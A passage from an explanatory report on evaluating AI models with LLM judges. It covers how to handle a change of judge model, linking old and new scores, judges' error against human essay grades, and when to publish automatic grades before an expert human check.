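2. If the two versions' rankings differ more than repeat runs of either version do, regrade everything or keep the old judge.
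3. If neither problem occurs but more than 10% of the proposals cross the pass mark, adjust the scores using the fixed set.

Mistral Small 3.2 fails the first check because it gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific reasons for each one. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have concluded that the model was somewhat more lenient than version 3.1.

Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds after seeing much of their data. On the larger set of proposals, all three pairs of judges fail the second check, including the Qwen pair, whose difference they describe as mainly a uniform shift. They then kept the thresholds fixed and tested them on a change of judge from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. With 48 proposals, the new judge was 0.45 standard deviations stricter, and the recommendation under the rule was to adjust the scores. On the larger set, it was 0.73 stricter.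 Adjusting the scores reduced disagreement about which proposals passed, from 33% to 19%. The small set was enough to identify the kind of change but probably led to an underestimate of its size. The judges gave overall scores, so the thresholds may not suit criteria that are only met or not met.

Linking makes old and new scores comparable, but both judges may still be wrong. In Sunkavalli's study, matching each judge's average to human scores on 100 essays reduced the judges' typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with people about individual essays. Correcting for judge error still requires expert grades from the evaluation itself.

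### Publishing automatic grades before the human study

An evaluator can publish automatic grades immediately and check them with experts later, or wait for the full human study. Iacono favours publishing a dated preprint, code and data first, and a peer-reviewed article later.

The grading needed to publish early costs little, but the evaluator has to pay for the later check and maintain two versions of the result. The main risk is that people act on the first score and never see the correction. Automatic grades are especially risky for pass-or-fail decisions. In Sunkavalli's study, with a pass mark of 600, the strictest of the cheap judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays, going by the human scores. After adjustment using 100 human-scored essays, it still wrongly failed 10% of all essays and wrongly passed 16%.

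Waiting takes more expert time and often many months. Buyers and regulators may have to decide without the result, or the result may describe a model they can no longer use. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model. This would keep the trial current but divide the evidence between models. If a trial of 400 people switches models halfway, each model is tested with only 200, and the margin of error for each is about 1.4 times as wide as it would be with all 400.

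For a current ranking, publishing early is usually better, provided the evaluator labels the scores provisional and announces the date and size of the expert check in advance. That check can use a random sample, so it needs far less expert time than a full human study. If a mistake could harm patients, the decision to use the system should wait for the human study, even if the automatic scores are already public.
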